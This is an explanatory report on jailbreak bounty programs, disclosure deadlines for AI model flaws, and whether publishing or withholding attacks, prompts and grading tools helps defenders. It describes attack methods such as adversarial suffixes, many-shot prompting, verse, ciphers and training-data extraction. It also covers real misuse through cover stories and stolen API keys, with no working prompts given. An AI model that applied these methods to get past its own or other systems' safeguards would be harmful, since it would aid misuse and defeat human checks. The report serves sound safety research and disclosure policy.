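The choice of questions matters even when they are all about weapons. In Anthropic's first trial, more than 30 reports got an acceptable answer to the easiest question and only four to the hardest. A developer that picked ten questions like the hardest one would make its safeguards look much stronger. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, but outsiders cannot check whether a developer has done so when the list is secret. OpenAI's spring 2026 round was narrower still, because a jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT but not in the Codex desktop app would not have qualified.

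### AI-written reports

A bounty program open to everyone has to review every report it receives. GitHub, which hosts software projects and has run a bounty for over a decade, wrote in 2026 that reports had risen sharply across the industry, partly because AI tools had made it easier to take up security research. In July, it split its program to manage the queue of reports (GitHub, 2026).

Since 27 July, GitHub has paid $10,000 for a critical flaw in its public program and at least $30,000 in its private one. Researchers qualify for the private program with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Those without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit at most four reports while they build one, a limit GitHub introduced to reduce careless and AI-generated submissions. A newcomer can still report a critical flaw, but earns at most a third of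 what a researcher in the private program would.

Jailbreak bounties are vulnerable to the same flood of submissions, because a model can write thousands of candidate prompts. Their submissions are easier to check, however, because software can test each prompt against a fixed list of questions. Anthropic's grader handled the many entrants in February, and by the company's count only 0.26% of its results would have changed on a second run. But automatic grading also gives testers an incentive to target the grader, as the first trial showed.

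### What an unclaimed prize shows

When nobody wins a bounty, the developer learns that the people it invited did not find a universal jailbreak in the time they spent. That result is useful, particularly if they were skilled and the reward was large, but it is weak evidence that no such jailbreak exists.

Testers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest system over about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. On the older design, they had found four in 695,000 attempts, or about one in every 174,000. If the new system were no stronger, and every attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would still have had roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. Real attempts are not independent, since a tester may spend thousands of them developing one method, and this makes the result even less certain. But the later testers had sample questions and scoring lists to help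 them, so their failure is somewhat stronger evidence that the new system is better.

The previous system is a clearer example of a bounty missing flaws. Bounty hunters attacked it 569,000 times without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have overestimated its safeguards.

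A prize may also go unclaimed because someone found a flaw but didn't report it to the bounty program. An academic might prefer publishing a paper to accepting a payment that comes with a non-disclosure agreement, and a criminal might prefer to keep the jailbreak.

A prize that someone wins is easier to interpret because it proves that the flaw exists and gives a rough idea of how much work it takes to find. That work rose from 27 hours to 100 when Anthropic replaced its older classifiers, though the second figure rests on a single success. OpenAI's announcements contain no comparable figures, so its $50,000 offer shows how much the company would pay for a universal jailbreak but not how hard one is to find.

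## Does warning developers before publication get flaws fixed?

Bounty programs have rules for where researchers send reports and what they may publish. Researchers who find a flaw outside a program have to agree on these things with the developer. They usually agree to keep the flaw private for a while, hoping the developer will fix it in that time. In the best-documented cases, developers did act on such warnings, but mostly by blocking the specific attack reported to them, and similar attacks sometimes still worked.

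### From finding a contact to testing the fix

The researcher first needs the right address, and Anthropic has published several. In 2024 it asked people to email safety problems to one address, and its May 2026 bounty rules give a different one for jailbreaks. Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 go through a HackerOne program. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* excludes model safety problems and gives a separate contact for them. Even with an address, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found they had to approach people they knew on the right teams to get attention, which most researchers cannot do.

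She then has to prove the flaw on a system that may change before anyone checks. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that a report include timestamps, steps for reproducing the flaw and a measure of how often the unwanted output appears. A claim that the model gave a dangerous answer is hard to check a week later, but if she reports that it did so in 34 of 50 new conversations on the morning of 3 March, engineers can look up which version they were running then and compare it with the next one.

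Telling every affected developer also takes time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers tell only one developer, or nobody. A central coordinator could do this, but for now the person who found the flaw usually does.

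The researcher and the developer also need to agree on a publication date, which gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Before that date, the researcher should test the fix with the attacks she reported and reworded versions of them, which she can do only if she still has an account.

### Transluce's 60-day policy

Transluce, the non-profit that founded the AI Evaluator Forum, has written rules for most of these steps. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, is meant to satisfy AEF-1, which requires evaluators to have such a policy.

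Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly undesirable, and likely to give malicious people meaningful help in causing harm soon. It must also have a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly install. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify. Transluce normally tells the developer about a vulnerability first, and usually publishes within 60 days if the system is open to the public. The two can agree on a longer wait if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

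Most of what Transluce assesses in models is behavioural flaws, such as flattering or manipulating users. For these flaws, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer, based on whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to install it while publication is delayed, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. For instance, if a chatbot routinely agrees with users' delusions, immediate publication could help people choose a safer product and would be of little use to criminals.

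Suppose Transluce, working without a contract, finds a universal jailbreak that works on public chatbots from two developers, A and B. The table uses invented numbers to show how the policy would apply to the finding at each step.

| Day | What happens | How the policy applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Transluce sends A a description of the jailbreak and 60 example prompts, and keeps another 40 to itself | The developer normally hears first, and Transluce may hold back some attacks so that it can check the fix |
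| 2 | Transluce warns B | It may warn other affected developers but does not have to |
| 25 | A installs a filter that stops all 60 prompts, but 30 of the other 40 still work | The withheld prompts reveal that A has blocked the examples without blocking the method |
| 50 | A is testing a better filter and asks for 10 days beyond the deadline | Transluce can agree, because A is making an effort |
| 70 | The new filter stops 38 of the 40, and Transluce publishes a description without the prompts | Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers |

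If A had never replied, Transluce would normally have published by day 60, still without the prompts. B might have received no warning if it offered researchers no safe harbor or had a pattern of retaliating against them. That exception gives companies a reason to treat testers well, but people harmed through B's chatbot would suffer some of the consequences.

Transluce may also depart from its rules when a developer gives it special access under a non-disclosure agreement, promising only to follow their spirit as far as the contract allows. Evaluators with the most access could therefore have the weakest right to publish. This may matter for the review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests that Transluce agreed to in November.

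The definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix, so it excludes a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop. The model's developer can no longer count on an early warning about such a jailbreak, though Transluce can still choose to give one. Transluce also has to judge whether a fix is feasible before asking the developer, which knows its own systems better.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of others

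Anthropic and OpenAI both receive reports of flaws from outsiders and report flaws in other organisations' software. They allow themselves more freedom to publish than they allow the people who report to them. The table compares their rules with Transluce's. Their rules for reporting flaws to others come from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which applies to reports made from January 2027, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

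| Who reports to whom | When the finder can publish | If the recipient stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce to AI developers | Usually within 60 days for security vulnerabilities | Transluce can publish at the deadline |
| Outsiders to Anthropic's bug bounty | After Anthropic confirms in writing | The rules set no deadline |
| Outsiders to OpenAI, for security flaws | After a fix or sufficient mitigation, on a schedule agreed with OpenAI | The policy sets no deadline |
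| Anthropic to software makers | After 30 or 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner | Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence, and to publish at the deadline |
| OpenAI to software makers | Usually once the maker consents | OpenAI may publish if the maker does not act diligently |

Anthropic's rules for reporting flaws to software makers also allow a 14-day extension if the maker is close to a fix, and cut the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic usually waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Researchers who report a flaw to Anthropic's own bounty program can expect an acknowledgement within three business days.

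OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days. It generally does not reserve a CVE number for a flaw that exists only on its own servers. A flaw in ChatGPT could therefore appear and disappear without being listed in the public CVE catalogue, even if OpenAI agreed that it was a vulnerability.

Both companies exclude jailbreaks from these incoming rules. Anthropic has a separate, more open channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

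### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

One of the best-documented warnings concerned privacy. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training text. They recovered more than ten thousand such passages for about $200 in fees, and some of the output contained real contact details.

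According to the team's post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, but the team did not understand it until 31 July, when they matched ChatGPT's output to a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. Several other researchers had already come across the same trick in early August, before OpenAI was told, but had not realised that the output was training data.

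After publication, 404 Media tried the attack on ChatGPT and got a refusal. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* says the reporter could apparently still trigger the behaviour in one of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. A fix on the developer's own servers may not protect customers who reach the model through another company.

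Two months later, engineers at Dropbox found a variation that OpenAI's filter missed. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how they used it to extract training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication, but it was blocking the variation by 29 January and let Dropbox publish on 19 March.

Breitenbach and Wood are inconsistent about whether OpenAI's first filter came before or after the November paper, so it is hard to tell whether the team's private warning or the publicity led to it. The January block is better evidence that private warnings work, because it appeared five days after Dropbox's report and seven weeks before Dropbox published anything.

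Neither filter removed the memorised text from the models. Nasr and colleagues had warned about this in their post, which distinguishes an exploit, meaning a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. Blocking one kind of prompt stops the exploit, but a different prompt may still reach the same text. Palo Alto Networks later tested several AI apps and found that one was still open to the 2023 attack, though most were not. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports triggering similar behaviour in a Google model, without trying to extract data, while an OpenAI model resisted. OpenAI has long since replaced the models that Nasr's team attacked.

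### Part of a production model, 2024

In March 2024 Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They had used ordinary paid access to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They warned every company they knew to be vulnerable, and got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layer. At OpenAI's request, they also left one figure about the size of a newer model out of the paper.

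OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The weakness was in what the APIs let customers see and adjust, so neither company had to retrain a model to address it. The changes made the attack harder but did not rule out every variation. Most of each model had never been vulnerable to this method.

### Jailbreak reports in 2025 and 2026

Developers have responded very differently to recent jailbreak reports. CERT/CC reported a jailbreak to OpenAI, which mitigated it before CERT/CC published it in January 2025. In October 2025, SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report.

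Between those extremes, a researcher may see a change but not know whether her report caused it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* mainly recommends making models always reason before answering. The team sent its report to a researcher at Anthropic, who said the responsible teams had it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model that does not let customers switch reasoning off. The team would like to believe that its report contributed, but acknowledges that it may not have. It expects the change to stop most current versions of the attack, though attackers might still get past the classifiers.

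Anthropic disputed the report by Amazon's researchers that led to export controls on Fable 5. When it suspended the model, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic showed a report on the jailbreak to Katie Moussouris, a security expert it was not paying, who called the behaviour "the model working as intended" in an interview quoted by Willison (2026). The company trained a new filter anyway, but the government was restricting its newest models at the time, which gave it a much stronger incentive than an email from a researcher would have.

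Good connections with developers do not guarantee a fix either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them, but contest the severity of its findings, choose their own timetable and do not promise to act. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging reports, since a written record could later help a victim prove that the company knew of the danger. This is plausible, but their essay offers no direct evidence that it explains any particular failure to respond, and a backlog of reports would look the same to outsiders.

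Some researchers don't warn developers before publishing. *ADVERSA* involved jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its author told none of the companies beforehand because the general techniques were already well known. That is a fair reason not to delay a paper, but a weaker reason not to send the developers the prompts that worked, which they could have used to test their current filters.

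### How often do developers reply?

People choose which reports to write about, so individual cases cannot show how often a warning leads to a fix. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) comes closer, finding that 257 of the 1,154 papers it analysed (about 22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the others probably had no flaw to disclose, and the figure covers computer security in general. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for jailbreak papers or measured how often developers reply to those papers' authors.

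Piao and colleagues counted how many AI companies promise researchers a response, not how many actually reply. Among companies with a disclosure policy, 65% of those that mentioned AI flaws said what response researchers could expect, typically with a timeline, compared with 31% of the rest. They also mention an earlier report about a flaw in several commercial language systems. That report drew little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

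Conferences could collect better figures with little extra work. Some already require authors to notify developers, so they could also ask when each developer replied, what it changed and whether the attack still worked when the final paper was due. If conferences published the totals, researchers could see which developers use the time they are given to fix flaws.

### Waiting when there is no fix

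The usual argument for delaying publication assumes that the developer will fix the flaw. OpenAI has said that such flaws cannot be fixed directly, and Piao and colleagues quote Google's view that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. If the companies are right, a researcher who waits 90 days to publish leaves users uninformed in the meantime, while anyone who already knows the attack keeps using it.

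But a developer can reduce the harm without removing the weakness. OpenAI's filter against the Dropbox variation and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 made the reported attacks much harder to use, though the underlying models could still produce the same answers. A developer that knows what an attack looks like can also search its records for people who have used it. Google keeps prompts sent through its API for 55 days, so an early warning could help it find accounts that a later one would miss. Anthropic's published draft severity scale includes the lack of a near-term mitigation as a possible reason to rate a jailbreak as more serious, which makes an early report more valuable.

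These measures do not affect copies of a model that people run on their own computers. A private warning to the developer achieves little for those copies unless the developer responds with a safer version and people choose to install it.

A developer can add filters to a model that runs on its own servers, which is a good reason to warn it before publication but a weaker reason to stay silent for 90 days. OpenAI needed five days in January 2024, and Anthropic needed less than three weeks in June 2026. These responses may be unusually fast, since slow ones attract less attention. Still, a researcher who expects only a filter could reasonably give the developer a few weeks, test reworded attacks once the filter is in place, and extend the wait only if the developer is still making progress.

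## What followed when attacks were published or withheld

Researchers have warned developers of an attack anywhere from a few days to several months before publishing. What they published has ranged from working code to a harmless poem about a cake. Five releases show the range.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) automated the search for strings of characters that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described an attack that exploits the very long inputs newer models accept. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) found that models often answered harmful requests written in verse. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues released their automated attack on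 classifiers. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* appeared in June 2026.

| Release | What the public got | Who heard first | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | The method, the code and some of the strings | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a few days earlier | Promised to keep improving their defences |
| Anthropic, 2024 | The method | Rival developers and academics, in confidence | Anthropic added safeguards before publishing |
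| Bisconti and colleagues, 2025 | The method and success rates, but none of the harmful poems | All the companies involved | Only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings |
| Davies and colleagues, 2026 | An outline of the method, without code or attack strings | Anthropic and OpenAI, at least six weeks earlier | Both reproduced the attack and built defences against it |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, 2026 | The method, with a database of attack features and prompt templates | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, in January 2026 | Unclear, because talks were still going on when the authors submitted the paper |

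No public report appears to trace an attack on a real victim to any of the five, though few people have been able to check.

### The 2023 strings

Zou and colleagues thought it right to "disclose this research in full". Their techniques were simple and resembled earlier ones, so they believed any dedicated team could have discovered them. Handmade jailbreaks were already circulating, so they expected publication to do little extra harm for the time being, but they thought the risk would grow as models began to act on their own.

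Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that the team withheld some of the strings from its release to prevent widespread misuse. This probably achieved little, because anyone who ran the code could generate more. Zico Kolter, a co-author, told Metz that "you can create as many of these attacks as you want".

The warning to developers had limited value for the same reason. Developers could block the strings in the paper, but the researchers knew of no way to stop every attack of this kind. The team had also developed its strings on downloadable models and then found that they worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, so an attacker could do most of the work without developers seeing it.

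Other researchers made heavy use of *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Zou, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, later described "a gold rush of research dedicated to both jailbreaking and defense". This description is on the website of Gray Swan, which one of them runs, so it comes from people with an interest in the paper's influence. But the method was still in use in May 2026, when *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* drew on it and other published attacks to assemble a set of 28 jailbreaks.

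A gold rush in both attack and defence could leave chatbots easier or harder to misuse. Counting the papers would not settle which.

### When the largest developers already knew

In 2024 Anthropic found a flaw in its own models as well as its competitors', so it could test defences before publishing. Training a model to refuse prompts that exploited the flaw only delayed the jailbreak. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Few jailbreak disclosures include a measured defence like this, though Anthropic gave no such figure for its competitors' models.

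Anthropic published the attack partly because it wanted help with a fix and thought others would soon find the same attack. It also argued that models did not yet pose catastrophic risks, so researchers should work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived. That last argument is weaker now, because two years later Anthropic considered one of its own models too capable at hacking for general release. A company that found a similar attack today might reasonably publish less.

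UK AISI took more precautions in February 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, its post about the attack by Davies and colleagues, reports that defeating Anthropic's classifiers took about $330 and 660,000 requests, and that defeating OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 took about $210 and 800,000 requests. A criminal could easily afford the fees, but the number of requests would be a serious obstacle, because an ordinary account that set off the filters so often would probably be closed. The developers had exempted the institute's accounts from bans.

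The attack was also hard to rebuild without the details the institute withheld. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. In 2023, by contrast, the authors held back examples but released the code that made them.

The largest developers learned of both the 2024 and the February 2026 attacks before the public did. They could start on a defence without publication, so publishing mainly benefited others, such as smaller developers and businesses that run their own filters. UK AISI hoped to inform these groups, and it would be useful to know how many of them have since adopted the monitoring it recommended.

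Some attacks never become public in any detail. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to their models, and the researchers found a range of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Outsiders can learn of such work but can rarely judge how much it improved the safeguards.

Researchers may also repeat work on attacks that were withheld. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* presents what its authors believe to be the first attack on commercial models that uses ciphers, which disguise requests in a code. The team reported it to Anthropic in April 2026. A month later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that 19 of its 28 jailbreaks used ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers attacking safeguards in use, so at least six of the cipher attacks must have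 come from them. Some of those testers had sent their work to Anthropic's bounty program, where the cipher team could not have seen it.

### Poems too dangerous to print

Bisconti and colleagues wrote 20 poems, each containing a harmful request, and sent them to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. They then used an AI model to turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard test into verse, which raised the share of unsafe answers from 8% to 43%.

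These rates measure how often the safeguards failed, not how much help an attacker would have received. Three AI models did most of the grading, and an answer could count as unsafe for going along with a request even if it contained no usable instructions.

The paper prints a harmless poem about a baker in place of the harmful ones. In a WIRED article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the researchers said the real poems were too dangerous to share because the attack was "probably easier than one might think". That ease is also a reason to doubt that withholding the poems protected much, since the paper's title reveals the main idea. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) applied the idea in Portuguese about a month later.

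Still, an attacker using the method has to write a poem that works. Withholding the 20 poems may have been worthwhile, since they succeeded more often than the machine-made ones, although the two sets contained different requests.

eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that the researchers contacted all the companies before publication and, according to Bisconti, heard back only from Anthropic. Publishing the results gave customers a comparison that private emails to the companies would not have, and a business choosing a chatbot can use the figures without reading the harmful poems. With the 1,200 converted prompts, the share of unsafe answers rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, from 9% to 66% for Google's, from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's, and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's.

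They also show that a defence was possible, since some developers' models already resisted most of the poems. To find out whether other developers' models have become as resistant, someone would have to run the same poems on later versions. Because the poems are private, only the authors and anyone they share them with can do that. The secrecy makes such a test more reliable, because a developer cannot simply have trained its model to refuse those 20 poems.

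### Jailbreaks posted for anyone to copy

Many jailbreaks are published outside research papers. The jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posts them on social media and keeps a public collection of prompts sorted by developer. Developers can read the collection and block the prompts in it, but criminals can copy new prompts as soon as they appear.

In *Do Anything Now* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. The users of 28 accounts had kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, and one highly effective prompt had stayed online for over 240 days. Developers have since replaced the models those prompts attacked, and newer counts are hard to find.

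Posts also give a poor idea of how serious a jailbreak is. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the British institute said that models look very easy to break on Twitter but hard to break in some companies' papers. A screenshot of one harmful answer may come from a method that works on hundreds of questions or from a single lucky attempt.

Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June 2026 led to this kind of disagreement. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had got past the restriction on cyberattacks within days. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that the posted material would not meaningfully help anyone with a sophisticated attack. They could both be right, because Schneier was judging whether the restriction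 held and Anthropic how much an attacker would gain.

Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a cyber jailbreak the full score for discoverability once it is public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Posting a jailbreak can therefore raise its rating, which gives the company a reason to deal with it sooner. The rule also lets Anthropic rate an attack as less severe because the finder has agreed to stay quiet, even if someone else might discover it independently. However, the scale would rate Pliny's jailbreak as "Informational" if Anthropic was right that it gave attackers nothing new.

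Anthropic's later threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one used Fable 5 or the related Mythos models, and it involved using a model's answers to train another. If Pliny's jailbreak had been very useful to criminals, some of them might have appeared in the report.

The evidence is thin, though. Customers had access to Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of that period because of the export controls. The report also describes notable cases that Anthropic detected and chose to include, so others may have gone unnoticed.

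### How real attackers got past safeguards

The attackers developers describe seldom seem to need advanced jailbreaks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes state-backed hackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and claimed to be checking a device for flaws. Google had earlier reported attackers posing as students or researchers, and people could think of such stories for themselves. The group also found that in early 2026 attackers had not yet made a breakthrough against the core security of the leading models.

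Some attackers focused on getting more accounts instead. Google found groups using scripts from GitHub to open premium accounts in bulk, or pooling several accounts so that losing one mattered less. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media organisations entirely on stolen API keys. Some of this traffic would have appeared in Anthropic's systems as the key owners' own.

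According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist asked instead for stories that cited anonymous sources. The change was improvised, with no sign of a published jailbreak.

Attackers read what researchers publish about ordinary software. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of prompts to analyse catalogued vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with a public collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases from a Chinese bug bounty platform. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group appeared to search bug bounty reports for information on their targets. One of them claimed to have collected bounties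 of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted.

Such people would probably use a published jailbreak if they needed one. They may have managed with a cover story so far, and if so, stronger safeguards could make published attacks more useful to them. Developers also have a good reason to leave working jailbreaks out of public reports, so their absence from these accounts does not prove that nobody used one.

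A developer can see only what happens on its own service, so if an attacker downloads a model, removes its safeguards and runs it at home, no developer has a record of the prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals planning mass attacks with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The code had features typical of AI writing, including a made-up severity score, so Google was highly confident that a model had helped, though it did not think the model was Gemini. It was not possible to tell from the exploit alone whether the criminals had jailbroken a commercial model or used one that never refused.

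Attackers can also buy access. Google describes an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" in which malicious services such as Xanthorox present themselves as independent. These sellers have no reason to reveal which jailbreak they use or where it came from, and their customers may not know.

### How to trace the effects of a release

Simply comparing what followed published and withheld attacks would be misleading, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack in full if they think it is harmless and to withhold it if they think it is dangerous. Full publication could then look safer than it is, even if every researcher chose sensibly.

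A better study would begin before publication. A developer with six weeks' notice could count the accounts already using the method, then count again after the paper appeared. It would have to plan ahead because usage records are not kept for long. Anthropic, for example, requires only 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5.

The developer would also have to separate attackers from other users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 accounts used a jailbreak in the month before publication and 2,050 in the month after. Most of the new users were researchers or curious customers. Investigators found that 10 of the earlier accounts and 30 of the later ones belonged to people preparing real attacks. The jailbreak therefore gained 2,000 users, but only 20 more attackers. If those 20 had previously used a different jailbreak, the paper may have changed their method without causing any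 additional attacks.

Developers already do similar work on hacking techniques. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Investigators could also record which jailbreak each account used, if any, and whether it was already public when the account first used it. The totals would show, without revealing any prompts, how often published jailbreaks are used in real misuse.

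Measuring the benefit to defenders requires repeated tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's comparison of developers' safeguards, estimates the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by randomly combining known building blocks. Researchers could run the same test before a new attack came out, then add the attack to the building blocks and run it again. The fall in cost would roughly measure how much the publication helped attackers. Further tests over the following months would show how quickly each developer made its models expensive to break again. If developers who had received a private warning recovered no faster than the others, the warning probably had not helped much.

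Researchers with minor jailbreaks could address the selection problem by randomly choosing which prompts to publish immediately and which to publish after 90 days. Developers could then compare misuse of the two groups. Publishing a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons would be irresponsible, so the trial would have to be limited to attacks that elicit information already easy to find elsewhere. Its results might not apply to the most dangerous attacks.

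## How to share research without spreading harmful outputs

After deciding how much of her attack to publish, a researcher still has to decide whether to share her other files. A jailbreak study usually leaves four kinds of material: the harmful requests, the attack prompts that got them past the safeguards, the model's answers, and the tools for scoring those answers. Their risks differ, so she can publish some and restrict access to others.

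### What each kind of file gives away

In the earlier example of the magicians' guild, the request is how to make a coin vanish, the attack prompt asks for a story that teaches the trick, and the answer is the story. A researcher would score the story against a list of the moves a correct explanation would include.

The request is normally the safest file to publish, because readers learn very little from a question. A very specific question can be an exception. For example, someone who reads a question about keeping a particular ingredient stable learns that people fail at that step.

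An attack prompt is riskier to publish than a model's harmful answer, because a reader can put a different request into it. But the prompt loses most of its value once developers block it, while the answer remains just as accurate after any fix and can be used without a model.

Some scoring tools are the most dangerous files in a study because they contain an answer key, in which an expert has written out the correct steps. In a study of weapons, that key could be more reliable than anything the model wrote. A general rubric or a trained classifier contains no key, but an attacker could still use it to pick the best of many attempts.

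### What the common datasets released

Zou, Wang and colleagues published all of AdvBench, the dataset they built for their 2023 attack. It has about 500 harmful instructions and a similar number of harmful sentences for a model to repeat. Most of the instructions are one-line requests that a reader could have thought up, so publishing them did little harm. But developers have the list too, and a model can learn to refuse those requests without becoming safer in general.

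*HarmBench* (2024) covers 510 behaviours. Some of its requests come with background text that makes them more specific and harder to answer with a search engine. Attacks succeeded much more often on these than on the standard requests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that the HarmBench team released its classifier, which matched human judgements about as well as GPT-4 did. Anyone can therefore rescore an attack with the same classifier, though they will also repeat its mistakes.

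The dataset in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) consists of detailed questions on subjects that the major developers all forbid. Each question has an answer that a grader can check against known facts. The scoring rubric works for any question, so it doesn't reveal harmful information.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) had the most careful review before release. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The team dropped questions that experts flagged as sensitive, and two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped assess the release against US export controls, which can apply to technical information as well as goods.

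Several recent studies have kept more back. The table compares the older datasets with three examples from 2025 and 2026.

| Work | What anyone can get | What the team kept back | Cost to someone checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | All the requests, and code for generating attacks | Some attack strings | Low, but developers may have trained on the list |
| *HarmBench* | The behaviours and the classifier | Little | Low, but she inherits the classifier's errors |
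| StrongREJECT | The questions and the rubric | Little | Low, but scores may shift if she uses a different model as grader |
| WMDP | Questions with answers | Questions that experts flagged | Low, but the test measures knowledge and not safeguards |
| *Involuntary In-Context Learning* | Prompt templates with the harmful parts removed | Full outputs, available on request | She must fill the gaps herself or apply to the team |
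| Bisconti and colleagues | A harmless sample poem and the success rates | The harmful poems | She must write her own poems, which may work better or worse |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Testing software and some attacks on downloadable models | The remaining attacks | She must ask the organisers to run the full test |

Redacting prompts or publishing stand-ins for them makes a failed replication hard to interpret. If the original jailbreak poems succeeded 62% of the time and another researcher's poems succeed 30% of the time, the model may have improved or the new poems may be less effective. Sharing the original prompts on request avoids that problem, but only while somebody answers the requests. If the contact is a doctoral student who changes jobs, requests may go to an address that nobody reads.

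### Judging an answer that nobody should try out

A grader has to judge whether an answer would help someone cause harm, and should do so without anyone following the answer's instructions. The crudest graders look for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count every other answer as a successful jailbreak, including nonsense.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that earlier automated graders greatly overstated jailbreaks' success compared with human judges. Its explanation was that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable. This effect may matter less now, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported the opposite for newer models in May 2026.

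StrongREJECT's own grader is a second model that checks whether the first model refused and rates how convincing and how specific its answer was, each from 1 to 5. The grader's instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), are to pick the higher score when in doubt and to comment on errors. It can comment only on errors it recognises, so a fluent, detailed but wrong recipe could score well.

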